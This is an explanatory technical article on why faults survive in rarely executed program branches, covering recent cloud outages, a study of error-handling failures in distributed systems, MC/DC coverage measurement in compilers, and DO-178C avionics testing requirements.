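# Testing and Formal Analysis of Rarely Executed Program Branches

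## Why faults survive in code that seldom runs

A branch is one of the routes a program can take at a point of choice, such as either side of an "if" statement. Rarely executed branches run only under unusual conditions, such as a full disk, a lost connection, a malformed record or a crashed server. Ordinary tests mostly reproduce ordinary conditions, so a fault in a rare branch can remain in working software for years. Software engineers have several ways to find such faults earlier, either by running the code or by analysing it without running it. The same difficulty arises for the contingency steps in a plan written by an AI system and, in a different form, for components whose behaviour comes from training, such as neural networks.

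Many rare branches are error handlers. When an operation fails, it signals this to the calling code by returning an error code or, in languages such as Java, by throwing an exception. An exception interrupts the normal sequence of steps and transfers control to another block of code, the error handler. The handler may retry the operation, shut the program down, or switch to a fallback. A fallback is a second-best way of providing the service, such as using an old copy of the data when the database is unreachable or a diesel generator when the mains fails.

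### The Google Cloud outage of June 2025

On 12 June 2025, requests to Google Cloud and Google Workspace began to fail around the world. In a preliminary notice the next day, Google (2025) said the outage lasted three hours and that an invalid automated quota update triggered it. Ventrata, a Google customer whose checkout and payments the outage disrupted, reproduces the full incident report that followed in *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025).

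Service Control, the component that failed, checks each incoming request against policies and quotas. On 29 May Google had added a new quota check to it and released the change region by region, which normally exposes a bad release while it affects only some users. But the new code ran only after a particular kind of policy change, and none occurred during the rollout, so the release reached every region without that code having run. Two weeks later a policy change with unintended blank fields entered the database, which copied it worldwide within seconds. The new code tried to follow a null pointer, a reference to data that was not there. It had no error handler for that case, so Service Control crashed, restarted and crashed again in every region.

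Google's engineers identified the cause within 10 minutes and had switched the path off within 40. The largest regions took longer to recover because of a second rare condition. In us-central1, the restarting tasks overloaded the database they all depended on, and recovery took up to about two hours and 40 minutes. Service Control did not make each task wait a random and growing interval before retrying, which is the usual remedy.

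Engineers call the stages of such an event fault, error and failure. *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2014) defines a fault as the initial root cause, which can be a software bug, a hardware malfunction or a misconfiguration. An error is the abnormal behaviour that a fault can produce, such as an exception, and a failure is a malfunction that users or operators notice. At Google, the missing check was a fault from 29 May onwards but harmed nobody for two weeks. The blank fields were a second fault. Together the two faults produced an error, the null pointer, which became a failure within seconds because no code handled it.

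Safety mechanisms are often rarely executed branches too. Cloudflare, which filters and delivers traffic for other companies' websites, has a killswitch that disables misbehaving rules (Cloudflare, 2025). Its staff had used the switch several times, but never on a rule whose action was "execute", meaning a rule that runs another set of rules. When they first did so, on 5 December 2025, the program correctly skipped the rule but then tried to read the results that the rule would have produced. Those results did not exist, so the program raised an exception. The bug, which had been in the code for many years, caused an outage that lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers who accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic.

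As Cloudflare pointed out, a language with stricter type checking prevents this kind of mistake, and its newer proxy, written in Rust, did not have it. But the remedy has limits, since the Rust version had crashed on a different rare branch less than three weeks earlier. *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025) explains that the software allowed at most 200 entries in a file that normally held about 60. A database change filled the file with duplicates, the program detected that the file was over the limit, and the code that received this error halted.

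A fallback that has been tested can still fail later, because the conditions around it change. Google Cloud (2026) reported that a British data centre lost power in October 2026, less than a week after its operators had load-tested the generators. The test had revealed problems, and the operators had opened the breaker on one of the two supply lines to fix them. When the other line failed, the control logic still sensed voltage on the far side of the open breaker, so it treated the site as powered and did not signal the generators to start.

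### The arithmetic of random testing

Suppose that a branch runs in one of every million executions on average, and that testers run the program on inputs drawn independently from the same mix that users supply. With p for the chance per run and n for the number of runs, the chance that the branch never runs is

(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−pn)

If each test has a one-in-a-million chance of running a branch, there is about a 90.5% chance that 100,000 independent tests will never run it. That chance is still 37% after a million tests, and it takes about three million to reduce it to 5%. A service that handles a billion requests a day will run the same branch about a thousand times daily, so users may encounter a fault that testing missed.

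A test may reach the branch without revealing the fault. If the handler fails in only a tenth of its runs, the chance of seeing the failure in any one test falls to one in ten million, and the number of tests needed rises from three million to thirty million. The chance also falls when several conditions must occur together. Three independent conditions, each present in one run in a hundred, coincide in one run in a million.

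The formula also tends to overstate the chance that testing will reveal a fault. It assumes that every run uses a fresh input, but a fixed test suite repeats the same inputs, so running it a hundred times adds very little. It also assumes that the rare case appears among the test inputs as often as it does in real use. During Google's rollout, the chance per request was zero because no policy that could trigger the fault existed, so another month of ordinary traffic would have revealed nothing. Testers do have some control over p, however, and can raise it to one by deleting the file or supplying a blank policy.

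### What 198 failures had in common

Yuan and colleagues studied how faults grow into failures in five widely used systems that store or process data across many machines: Cassandra, HBase, the Hadoop Distributed File System (HDFS), Hadoop MapReduce and Redis. They collected severe tickets dated 2010 or later from the projects' issue trackers and discarded those that the same person had reported and fixed, since these probably came from testing. They then drew 198 of the remaining tickets at random, about 40 per system. Two people separately traced each failure from root cause to symptom through the logs, code and patch before agreeing on a classification. The team also reproduced 73 of the failures by hand.

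Forty-eight of the 198 failures were catastrophic, meaning that all or most users lost normal access to the system. In 44 of these (92%), an initial fault produced a non-fatal error, which the software explicitly signalled but then handled incorrectly. The same sequence occurred in only 25% of the other 150 failures. In all but one case, the developers had anticipated the error and written code to check for it.

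| What went wrong in the 48 catastrophic failures | Share | What would have exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Handler ignored the error, or only logged it | 25% | Reading the handler |
| Handler caught too broad a class of exceptions and shut the system down | 8% | Reading the handler |
| Handler contained a "TODO" or "FIXME" note | 2% | Reading the handler |
| Handler was wrong whenever it ran | 23% | Running the handler once |
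| Handler was wrong in a situation nobody had foreseen | 34% | Knowledge of the system and of how its surroundings can fail |
| Error handling was not at fault | 8% | |

The top three rows make up the 35% that Yuan and colleagues call trivial mistakes. One of them took down an entire HDFS cluster and looked, in simplified form, like this:

```
try:
    register this machine with the master
catch any exception:
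    exit
```

The developers had intended the error handler to shut down a storage machine only when software versions did not match. But the handler caught every exception, so when a momentary glitch in the master raised a different one, every storage machine shut itself down. In MapReduce, a handler that contained little more than a "TODO" comment and a log message disabled a production cluster of 4,000 machines.

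The trivial 35% and the further 23% add up to the study's much-quoted 58%, the share of catastrophic failures that simple testing of error handlers could have caught. A reviewer could find the trivial faults by reading the code, without running a test. For the 23%, a test suite with full statement coverage of the handlers, meaning one that runs every statement in them at least once, would have exposed the fault. One such handler, in HBase, ran only if a server died just after opening a portion of a table and a third server then opened the same portion before the master had recorded the first opening. The handler aborted and the whole cluster went down, so any test that reached the handler would have exposed the fault.

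Error handlers are hard to reach in testing. Of all 198 failures, 77% needed more than one input event, and in 88% of those the order of events mattered. Conventional testing starts the system, feeds it work and injects errors along the way. Hadoop's developers had a tool that did this, but it had missed these failures. Yuan and colleagues recommend starting at the handler instead and working backwards to a test that reaches it. This appears practical from their other figures. Three machines were enough to trigger 98% of the failures, 74% occurred every time the right events arrived in the right order, and 77% could be reproduced by a unit test, which is a small test of one part of a program.

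The remaining 34% are harder to find. In one HDFS case, a client with defective memory misread nearly every block of data and reported each copy as corrupt. The master accepted the reports without checking the copies, and once the client had reported all the copies of a block, the master marked that block as lost for everyone. The handler worked well for an ordinary damaged block, so running it would have revealed the fault only if the tester had thought of a broken client. Yuan and colleagues offer no method for finding such faults.

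### Aspirator

To find out how common the trivial mistakes were, Yuan and colleagues wrote Aspirator, a checker that scans compiled Java code without running it. Aspirator checks the handler for each instruction that can throw an exception and warns if the handler is empty or only logs, carries a "TODO" or "FIXME" note, or catches a broad class of exceptions and then shuts the program down. If the developers had used it and fixed what it found, they would have prevented a third of the catastrophic failures in the four Java systems.

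In the current versions of nine distributed systems, Aspirator found 121 new bugs and 379 bad practices, and raised 115 false alarms. Each scan took under 15 seconds, and most of the projects already ran other checkers on every change. The researchers counted a handler as a bug if they could definitely connect it to a possible failure, and as a bad practice if they could not determine its consequences. They submitted 87 of the bad practices to the developers, who confirmed or fixed 58 and rejected 17.

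Comments in the code give some idea of why such handlers exist. A programmer wrote above one empty handler in HBase that the exception would never happen, but an integer overflow could cause it, and users might then have lost data. A comment in another system read "Why this can happen? Ask God not me." Deadlines also matter. When the researchers ran Aspirator on its own source code, it found five empty handlers that they had added so that the program would compile.

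### How far the 92% carries

Forty-eight cases is a small sample. The 95% confidence interval (Wilson's method) is about 80% to 97% for the 44 of 48, and about 44% to 71% for the 58%. HBase alone supplied 21 of the 48 cases, so one project's habits strongly influence the results. All five systems handle data on clusters, and Yuan and colleagues warn that the findings may not extend to telecommunication networks or scientific computing.

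The 92% figure is high partly because the study selected catastrophic failures. Systems of this kind can lose a machine and carry on, so when one goes down entirely, its recovery code has usually failed. The figure also does not give the odds that any particular handler is wrong, because the study sampled failures and so left out the errors that handlers dealt with properly. Aspirator found 121 definite bugs in 36,745 handlers, or about one in 300, which gives a rough sense of how much lower those odds are, though the tool looks for only three patterns.

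Yuan and colleagues cite an older study with similar but lower figures. In IBM's MVS operating system in the late 1980s, faulty error recovery caused 21% of all failures and 36% of those with high impact. *Studying the Prevalence of Exception Handling Anti-Patterns* (2017) searched 16 open-source projects for 19 kinds of bad handler, and according to *Assessing Exception Handling Testing Practices in Open-Source Libraries* (2021) all 19 were widespread in every project. Careless handlers are therefore unlikely to be confined to data systems, but this finding does not link them to outages. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review that covers 11 empirical studies of cloud failures, lists slow diagnosis, complex dependencies, faulty automation and architectural debt as the recurring problems. It does not list error handlers, although "faulty automation" could well include some.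 None of these studies repeats the 2014 measurement. The evidence suggests that bad error handling is a leading cause of total outages in systems built to survive partial ones, but the exact share is uncertain and varies with the system.

### Three separate tasks

Preventing the failures in the study takes different kinds of work. One is measuring which code the tests have run, so that the team can direct its effort at handlers that have never executed. Statement coverage is the simplest such measure; MC/DC, which civil aviation uses, also requires evidence that each condition in a decision can independently change the outcome. Another is forcing the remaining branches to run, for instance by fault injection, which means making an operation fail on purpose. Fault injection would have exposed the fault in the HBase handler that aborted the cluster. It might have missed the fault in the HDFS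 master that accepted a broken client's reports, because that fault appeared only under a pattern of events that nobody had imagined. No team can run every pattern, since ten distinct events can arrive in more than 3.6 million orders. Finding such faults requires reasoning about all possible executions together, from a mathematical description of the program and of everything around it that can go wrong.

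## How MC/DC measures what the tests have exercised

A coverage figure describes a program's tests rather than the program itself. To obtain one, engineers run the tests on a copy of the program compiled to log its execution, then calculate how much of the code's structure the tests exercised. The result depends heavily on which parts of the structure they count. A test suite can score 100% on one measure and leave a rare branch almost unexamined, so anyone judging a coverage figure first needs to know which measure it uses.

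Most of the measures concern the logic that selects a branch and use two terms from the avionics standards. A condition, such as "speed is above 60", is a Boolean expression (one that is either true or false) that contains no Boolean operators. A decision is a whole Boolean expression, built from one or more conditions with operators such as *and*, *or* and *not*. A condition that appears twice in a decision counts as two conditions.

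### From single statements to every combination

*A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) compares the usual coverage measures on the decision (A or B). In the table, TF means a test in which A is true and B is false, and the last column gives wrong code that would pass the tests.

| Measure | What the tests must do | Tests that suffice for (A or B) | Wrong code that still passes |
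|---|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | Run every statement at least once | TT | A and B |
| Decision coverage | Give every decision both outcomes | TF, FF | A alone |
| Condition coverage | Give every condition both values | TF, FT | A branch that the program always takes |
| Condition/decision coverage | Give every decision both outcomes and every condition both values | TT, FF | A alone; B alone; A and B |
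| MC/DC | Also show that each condition independently affects the outcome | TF, FT, FF | A or B, but not both |
| Multiple condition coverage | Try every combination of condition values | TT, TF, FT, FF | None |

Statement coverage doesn't measure whether the tests have exercised a decision's logic. To cover the body of an "if", the tests only have to make the decision true once, and a test with both conditions true (TT) does that whether the programmer wrote *or* or *and*. Glenford Myers, whose testing textbook the tutorial quotes, considered the measure so weak that it is generally useless. His judgment is too harsh for error handlers that have never run, because running them once would have exposed several of the faults that Yuan and colleagues studied.

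For the decision "A or B", decision coverage requires both outcomes, which TF and FF provide. But B is false in both tests, so the results would be the same if the programmer had forgotten B. Condition coverage requires A and B each to take both values. TF and FT satisfy this, but both make the decision true, so the testers never see the program skip the branch. TT and FF satisfy both requirements, but A and B have the same value in each test, so nobody can tell which of them determined the outcome.

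Modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC, therefore also requires the tests to show that each condition can change the decision's outcome on its own. The two runs that show this for a condition are called an independence pair. The formal definition also requires the tests to use every point of entry and exit in the program. For (A or B), the pair for A is TF and FF, and the pair for B is FT and FF. These three tests rule out A alone, B alone and (A and B). The only wrong function they don't rule out is "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of A and B is true, because no test makes both true. Multiple condition coverage rules that out too, but it needs 2^n tests for a decision with n independent inputs.

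### Four tests for a backup system

Suppose that a flight control function contains this code:

```
if (primary_failed or sensors_disagree) and airborne:
    engage_backup()
gain = limit / (speed - stall)
```

Its decision has three conditions and so eight possible combinations. Four tests achieve MC/DC:

| Test | Primary failed | Sensors disagree | Airborne | Backup engages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
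| TFT | true | false | true | yes |
| FFT | false | false | true | no |
| FTT | false | true | true | yes |
| TFF | true | false | false | no |

TFT and FFT differ only in whether the primary has failed, and the backup engages in only one of them, so this pair isolates the first condition. FTT and FFT isolate the sensor condition in the same way, and TFT and TFF isolate "airborne". The expected results in the last column have to come from a written requirement. If the tester copied them from the program's output, the tests would pass whatever the code did.

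Two tests, TTT and FFF, would be enough for 100% condition/decision coverage. But both tests would also pass if the programmer had written only "if airborne", which would engage the backup on every flight. FFT exposes that mistake. There are 256 Boolean functions of three conditions, and the four tests rule out 240 of them. One of the 15 wrong functions that remain has an exclusive *or* in place of the *or*, so the backup stays off when the primary has failed and the sensors also disagree. The tests omit TTT, the only combination that would reveal this. MC/DC also places no requirement on the values of speed and stall, although the division fails when they are equal.

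The result can depend on how the programmer lays out the code. A common style is to split a long decision into two assignments:

```
fault  = primary_failed or sensors_disagree
engage = fault and airborne
```

Both lines contain decisions, since the standard's definition applies to every Boolean expression and not only to those in an "if". But Hayhurst and colleagues show that, for logic with this structure, the tests TFT, FTF and FFT achieve MC/DC on each line separately without achieving it on the single-line version. In those tests the sensors disagree only while the aircraft is on the ground, where the backup must stay off anyway. If the first line ignored the sensors, all three tests would still pass unless somebody checked the intermediate value of "fault". A reviewer who sees full MC/DC on heavily split code should therefore ask whether the tests also exercise the combined logic.

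A reviewer can also check a claim of MC/DC by hand. In the tutorial's method, the reviewer draws the decision as a circuit of logic gates, writes each test's values along the wires, and crosses out any value that cannot influence the final output. The remaining values must include a minimum set for each gate. An *and* gate needs one test with every input true and, for each input, one in which that input alone is false. An *or* gate needs one test with every input false and, for each input, one in which that input alone is true. Finally, the reviewer confirms that the recorded outputs match the expected ones.

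One of the tutorial's exercises shows why counting tests is not enough. The software starts a ground test only if maintenance staff have requested it, the request is valid, the aircraft's weight is on its wheels and neither engine is running. The exercise provides six tests, the usual minimum for five conditions. But one test has both engines running, another has only engine 1 running, and none has only engine 2 running. A program that omitted the check on engine 2 would pass all six and could start the ground test with that engine running.

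### Unique-cause and masking MC/DC

The pairs for the backup function all follow unique-cause MC/DC, the stricter of two accepted rules. It allows only the condition in question to change between the two tests of a pair. Such pairs are easy to recognise without analysing the logic, because if only one condition changed and the outcome changed too, that condition was responsible.

The rule can be impossible to satisfy when conditions depend on each other. The decision (A and B) or (A and C) has four conditions under the standard's definition, because each A counts separately, but no test can change one A without changing the other. Masking MC/DC deals with this by letting other conditions change between the two tests, as long as the logic guarantees that they cannot have affected the outcome. A false input to an *and* masks the other inputs, because the result is false whatever they are, and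 a true input to an *or* does the same. In this example, the tester sets B to true and C to false. The false C masks the second A, so any change in the outcome must come from the first.

Masking also makes more pairs available in ordinary decisions. In the backup function, FTT and TFF differ in all three conditions, so unique-cause MC/DC does not accept them as a pair for "airborne". Masking MC/DC does, because (primary failed or sensors disagree) is true in both tests, so only "airborne" can explain the different outcomes. That condition has three unique-cause pairs and nine masking pairs. The extra pairs save work because testers write their tests from the requirements and then look for pairs among those tests.

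In *An Investigation of Three Forms of the Modified Condition Decision Coverage (MCDC)*, a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, Chilenski (2001) tested whether the relaxation made MC/DC weaker. He compared unique-cause, masking and a hybrid that permits masking only between dependent conditions, using logic from real avionics and generated expressions with deliberate mistakes. The three forms detected mistakes about equally well, and he recommended masking because it is easier to satisfy. Members of an international team of certification authorities had agreed in February 2001 that masking should be acceptable. Chilenski's work had not yet been reviewed externally at that time, and the white paper put to the authorities warned against relying on his comparison of error detection. It argued instead that unique-cause and masking MC/DC guarantee the same minimum tests at every logical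 operator.

### How many tests a decision needs

For a decision with N conditions that each appear once, Chilenski shows that unique-cause MC/DC needs at least N + 1 tests. Masking needs at least

⌈2√N⌉

tests, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.

Both formulas can be understood by drawing each test as a dot and, for each condition, a line between the two tests that isolate it. N conditions therefore give N lines. Under unique-cause MC/DC, moving along a line changes only that line's condition. The lines can't form a closed loop, because following one would change several conditions once each without changing them back, and so couldn't return to the starting values. N lines without a loop connect at least N + 1 dots, so N conditions need at least N + 1 tests.

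Under masking, several conditions can change along one line, so the lines can form loops and tests can share more of them. But each line must still connect a test that comes out true to one that comes out false. If *a* tests come out true and *b* come out false, there are at most *a* × *b* lines, so *a* × *b* must be at least N. The total *a* + *b* is smallest when both equal √N, so at least 2√N tests are needed.

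The gap between the measures becomes enormous in long decisions. With 36 conditions that can all vary freely:

| Measure | Tests | Time at 100 tests a second |
|---|---|---|
| Masking MC/DC, minimum | 12 | 0.12 seconds |
| Unique-cause MC/DC, minimum | 37 | 0.37 seconds |
| Multiple condition coverage | 2^36, or about 69 billion | about 22 years |

Twelve tests are enough only if the decision has a suitable structure, such as six groups of six conditions, with *or* inside each group and *and* between the groups. Six tests make the decision true. The first sets the first member of every group to true and everything else to false, the second does the same with the second member, and so on. Six more tests make the decision false, each by setting all the conditions in one group to false. Every condition then has a pair among the 12 tests. If *and* joins all 36 conditions in a row, masking does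 not reduce the number of tests, and both forms need 37. Hayhurst and colleagues report that the two forms generally need the same number, so a team should not plan on a test count that grows only with the square root of the number of conditions.

Fewer tests leave more room for error, but less than the figures suggest. Chilenski models a mistake as code that implements the wrong Boolean function. Each additional test with a new combination of inputs halves the number of functions that could still pass, so only about one wrong function in 4,000 would pass 12 tests. Programmers are far more likely to confuse *or* with exclusive *or* than to write an arbitrary function, so real mistakes are not a random sample of all possible functions. The calculation is therefore more useful for comparing the two forms than for predicting how many faults the tests will find.

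Decisions with 36 conditions do exist, but they are very rare. Hayhurst and colleagues reproduce Chilenski's counts of every logical expression in the software of five avionics units, written in Ada, which came from two aircraft models in 1995:

| Conditions in the expression | Expressions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16,491 | 81.4% |
| 2 | 2,262 | 11.2% |
| 3 to 5 | 1,207 | 6.0% |
| 6 to 10 | 219 | 1.1% |
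| 11 to 35 | 75 | 0.4% |
| 36 to 76 | 2 | 0.01% |
| Total | 20,256 | |

MC/DC adds nothing to decision coverage for the 16,491 expressions with a single condition, because the condition is the whole decision. Only the other 3,765 need extra tests, and about 60% of those have just two conditions and need three tests instead of two. The extra work is therefore concentrated in a few hundred long expressions. However, five units from 1995 are a narrow sample, and a team can easily count the conditions in its own code before estimating the effort.

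### How compilers record MC/DC

For a long time engineers did most of this analysis by hand or with specialist tools that modified the source code. According to Kvalsvik (2025), in *Modified Condition/Decision Coverage in the GNU Compiler Collection*, the commercial Green Hills compiler added built-in support in 2019, Clang in 2023 and GCC in 2024, with version 14. Kvalsvik wrote the GCC feature. Clang and GCC are free and widely used, so teams outside aviation can now measure MC/DC at little cost.

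These compilers insert extra instructions around each condition. They also have to allow for short-circuit evaluation. In C and many other languages, the program evaluates the conditions in a decision from left to right and stops as soon as the result is certain. If A is true in (A or B), the program never evaluates B.

GCC works out in advance, for each possible outcome of each condition, which earlier conditions that outcome masks. Kvalsvik's method amounts to imagining the decision evaluated backwards. Reading (x1 or x2) from right to left, a true x2 would settle the matter before the program reached x1, so x2 = 1 masks x1. His example is the five-condition decision

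(x1 or x2) and (x3 or x4) and x5

for which the masking table has four entries:

| Outcome | Conditions it masks |
|---|---|
| x2 = 1 | x1 |
| x4 = 1 | x3 |
| x4 = 0 | x1, x2 |
| x5 = 0 | x1, x2, x3, x4 |

While the program runs, it credits each outcome as it occurs and cancels the credit of any condition that the outcome masks. With the input 01001, meaning that x2 and x5 are true and the rest false, this happens:

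| Step | Outcome | Credit cancelled | Credit held after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x1 = 0 | | x1 = 0 |
| 2 | x2 = 1 | x1 | x2 = 1 |
| 3 | x3 = 0 | | x2 = 1, x3 = 0 |
| 4 | x4 = 0 | x2 | x3 = 0, x4 = 0 |

After step 4 the second bracket is false, so the whole decision is false and the program skips x5. The program evaluated four conditions, but MC/DC correctly counts only two outcomes, because with x3 and x4 both false the first bracket could not have changed the result. Plain condition coverage would have counted all four.

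Full MC/DC requires ten credits here, one for each value of each condition. Four more inputs supply the other eight: 10101 earns x1 = 1, x3 = 1 and x5 = 1; 01011 earns x2 = 1 and x4 = 1; 00101 earns x1 = 0 and x2 = 0; and 10100 earns x5 = 0. The total is five tests, which is the minimum for masking MC/DC with five conditions and one fewer than unique-cause MC/DC requires.

The record needs only two bits per condition, one for each value. *Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) and compiler implementations* (MaskRay, 2024) traces this scheme to an earlier paper on measuring MC/DC efficiently. GCC stores the bits in fixed-size blocks, which limits a decision to 32 or 64 conditions, depending on the machine. It derives the masking table from its internal map of the program's possible execution paths rather than from the source text, so the same mechanism works for C, C++ and D. It does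 not work for Go because GCC translates Go's decisions into a different form.

A developer switches the feature on with the option `-fcondition-coverage` and reads the results with `gcov --conditions`. The results can omit some logic because, according to the notes to the GCC patch that added the feature, the compiler may rewrite expressions containing constants before it inserts the instructions that record coverage. A line such as `int x = a ? 0 : 1`, which sets x to 0 if a is true and to 1 otherwise, then gets no branch or condition coverage. The percentage covers only the decisions that the compiler kept, so a reviewer should compare those decisions with the source code.

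Clang instead records which combinations of condition values occur during testing. LLVM (2022), the project behind Clang, presented the original design at a developers' meeting. Each decision has a row of bits in memory, with one bit for every combination that a test could produce, so a decision with three conditions has eight bits. When a test runs the decision, the program sets the bit for the combination that occurred, and a separate tool later searches the recorded combinations for independence pairs. Because the row could double in length with each added condition, the developers at first limited decisions to six conditions.

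They relaxed the limit in 2024. According to LLVM's user manual for the feature, *Source-based Code Coverage*, a decision may now have up to 32,767 conditions and about 2.1 billion combinations, though one passage still mentions the old limit of six conditions. Short-circuit evaluation keeps the number of combinations low in most code, because those that differ only in skipped conditions count as one. Thirty-six conditions joined by *and* produce only 37 combinations, but 36 conditions arranged as 18 pairs of the form (a and b), joined by *or*, produce 524,287. When a decision exceeds the limits, Clang prints a warning and leaves it out of the MC/DC figure, so a high percentage may exclude the most complicated logic in the program. Clang also leaves out single-condition decisions, which ordinary branch coverage already handles.

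In LLVM's reports, full branch coverage means that each condition the program evaluated was true at least once and false at least once. With short-circuit evaluation, this amounts to MC/DC for (A or B) but not for the backup function, though programmers may assume it always does. The tests TFT, FTF and FFT achieve 100% branch coverage of the backup function because they make every condition both true and false, even after short-circuiting. But the sensors disagree only in FTF, when the aircraft is on the ground. A program that never engaged the backup for disagreeing sensors would therefore pass all three tests with 100% branch coverage, and only the MC/DC figure would reveal the gap in testing.

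### Patterns in Rust

Several safety-critical industries would like to use Rust, a newer systems language, but the standards did not anticipate that much of its branching would use no Boolean operators. Instead, the programmer writes a pattern and the program checks whether a value fits it. *Towards Modified Condition/Decision Coverage of Rust* (Zaeske, Albini and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a pattern that accepts a list only if it has exactly three entries, the first holds a value, the second is empty, and the third holds a value of at least 1. The pattern produces a single yes or no that depends on five separate checks, but the standard's literal definition of a decision does not cover it.

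One proposal is to count a pattern as a decision if some value of the right type can fail to match it, and to count each part that can itself fail as a condition. Applying this rule requires knowing the types involved. For example, the range 0 to 255 can fail to match a 32-bit integer but matches every unsigned 8-bit integer, so there is no decision to test in the second case.

Error handling in Rust depends on this kind of branch. A function that can fail usually returns a value containing either a result or an error, and the programmer writes a question mark after the call to pass any error up to the caller. The compiler turns the question mark into a pattern match with an early return. A tool that looked only for *and* and *or* would miss an error path at every question mark. Each of these branches has a single condition, so decision coverage would be enough to check them.

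According to Zaeske and colleagues, MC/DC for Rust has to be measured inside the compiler or in a tool that reuses much of it. Rust programs make heavy use of macros, which generate other code during compilation. The compiler tracks which names belong to a macro and which to the surrounding program. A separate tool that expanded the macros first would lose this information and might change what the program does.

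By 2024, volunteers had added partial MC/DC support to rustc, the main Rust compiler, as an experimental option. The compiler's developers removed it in 2025. In *Rollup merge of #144999*, Zalathar, the maintainer who had originally accepted the code, explained that he had hoped contributors would make it clearer over time, but that it had become a major burden on the upkeep of the other coverage features. In a project goal for 2026, Rust contributors argue that Rust cannot be used in aviation's most critical software, or the equivalent fields in cars and industry, until rustc measures both decision coverage and MC/DC. The proposed definitions for patterns are therefore more advanced than the tools. The alternative is GCC's separate Rust compiler. Kvalsvik found that it could already record MC/DC, but it was still experimental in GCC 14.

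## Meeting the MC/DC requirement in DO-178C and dealing with uncovered code

The MC/DC requirement for aircraft software comes from DO-178C, which sets objectives for developing and checking that software. It dates from 2011 and is still the current version, according to *DO-178() Software Standards Documents & Training*, a page from its publisher, RTCA. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts DO-178C as one way, but not the only way, to show that software meets the airworthiness regulations. Applicants who choose it should satisfy every objective for their software's level, according to the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017). The EU's aviation safety agency (EASA) took the same position in *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017).

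### Levels A to D

Safety engineers assess how the failure of a function would affect the aircraft, and the severity of that effect sets the minimum level for the function's software.

| Level | Worst result of a failure | Requirements that need tests | Structural coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | High-level and low-level | Statement, decision and MC/DC |
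| B | Hazardous: a large loss of safety margin, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | High-level and low-level | Statement and decision |
| C | Major: a significant loss of safety margin or a much heavier workload for the crew | High-level and low-level | Statement |
| D | Minor: a slight loss of safety margin | High-level only | None |

A level A error handler that may never run in service needs the same MC/DC as code that runs every second, because the software level does not depend on how often the code runs. At level D, an error handler can enter service without ever having run if it has no high-level requirement.

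The last two columns follow Hayhurst and colleagues, who describe the previous version, DO-178B, but the FAA treats the two versions' levels as consistent. Slides on certifying Linux from the Linux Plumbers Conference, a meeting of kernel developers, quote the same three structural coverage objectives from DO-178C.

The FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014) lists MC/DC, condition, dead code and deactivated code among the new or revised terms in DO-178C. According to Patmos Engineering's *DO-178B and DO-178C Differences*, the new definition of MC/DC allows masking and short-circuit forms as well as unique-cause, so DO-178C now includes the relaxation that Chilenski recommended in 2001.

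An assessor may still encounter DO-178B on a new project. The FAA lets companies keep their established DO-178B processes if these have no known deficiencies, have not changed significantly and have already produced certified software of at least the same level. A company that does this cannot claim that its software satisfies DO-178C.

### From requirements to a coverage figure

Testing under DO-178C starts from the written requirements. High-level requirements describe what the software must do, and low-level ones are detailed enough to write code from. For each requirement, testers write normal tests, which use valid inputs, and robustness tests, which use invalid inputs or abnormal conditions. For example, if an output must come on above 2,500 feet, good normal tests include 2,499, 2,500 and 2,501 feet. A robustness test might supply no altitude, and the requirements have to state what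 the software should do in that case. Most tests of error handlers are robustness tests, so a handler without a requirement will probably not be tested.

The team next reviews whether every requirement has adequate tests of both kinds, and only then measures how much of the code those tests exercised. Code counts as exercised only if the test also compared its behaviour with the requirement, so running a branch without checking the result does not count.

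The structural measurement is necessary because the same requirement can lead to different code. In an example from Hayhurst and colleagues, software has to monitor whether a stop light is red. One programmer might read the red lamp directly, while another might write

```
red_on = not green_light and not yellow_light
```

A test with the red lamp on and another with the green lamp on would cover the first version completely, but MC/DC on the second also needs a test with the yellow lamp on. The person who writes the tests may not know which version the programmer chose. The two versions give different answers when all three lamps are dark, although the tutorial treats them as equivalent. A robustness test should reveal this difference.

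Measuring coverage can also reveal functions that no requirement calls for. Tests written from requirements are unlikely to exercise them, so these functions appear in the coverage report as unexecuted code.

### Why a test written from the code does not count

When a branch has not run, the quick solution is to read the code, find an input that reaches the branch and record whatever the program does as the expected result. DO-178C does not accept this. Suppose that the programmer of the backup function wrote *and* where the requirement called for *or*:

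```
if (primary_failed and sensors_disagree) and airborne:
    engage_backup()
```

A tester who worked from this code might choose the inputs TTT, FTT, TFT and TTF. These inputs achieve full MC/DC, and the program passes all four tests because the tester expects the backup to engage only for TTT. But the aircraft would have no backup if the primary failed while the sensors agreed. A tester who worked from the requirement would expect the backup to engage for TFT, and the test would fail.

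Another reason, given in a clarification of DO-178B that Hayhurst and colleagues reproduce, is that tests derived from the code cannot reveal a requirement the programmer forgot to implement, because there is no code for it.

Testers can still use the coverage report to find the case they missed, and a tool can suggest an input that reaches it. They then need to find the requirement that governs this case and take the expected result from it. If they can't find one, another test will not solve the problem.

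### What an uncovered branch can mean

| Cause | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Missing test | A requirement covers disagreeing sensors, but no test makes them disagree in flight | Write the test from the requirement |
| Missing requirement | A programmer added a timeout that nobody had specified | Decide whether the timeout is wanted; then either specify and test it or remove it |
| Dead code | Code for a sensor that the aircraft no longer carries | Remove it, assess what the removal affects and repeat the relevant tests |
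| Deactivated code | An option for a different aircraft model | Test it in the configuration that uses it, or show that nothing can switch it on by accident |
| Defensive code | A default branch for a mode number that should never occur | Specify the response and force the invalid value in a test, or justify the gap by analysis |

Traceability records, which link each requirement to its code and tests, help distinguish these causes. Electronic Design's *DO-178C Enhances Safety-Critical Avionics Software Development* lists the common gaps as requirements with no test, requirements with no code, and code with no requirement. If the uncovered branch traces to a requirement, a test is probably missing. If it doesn't, either the requirement is missing or the code should not be there.

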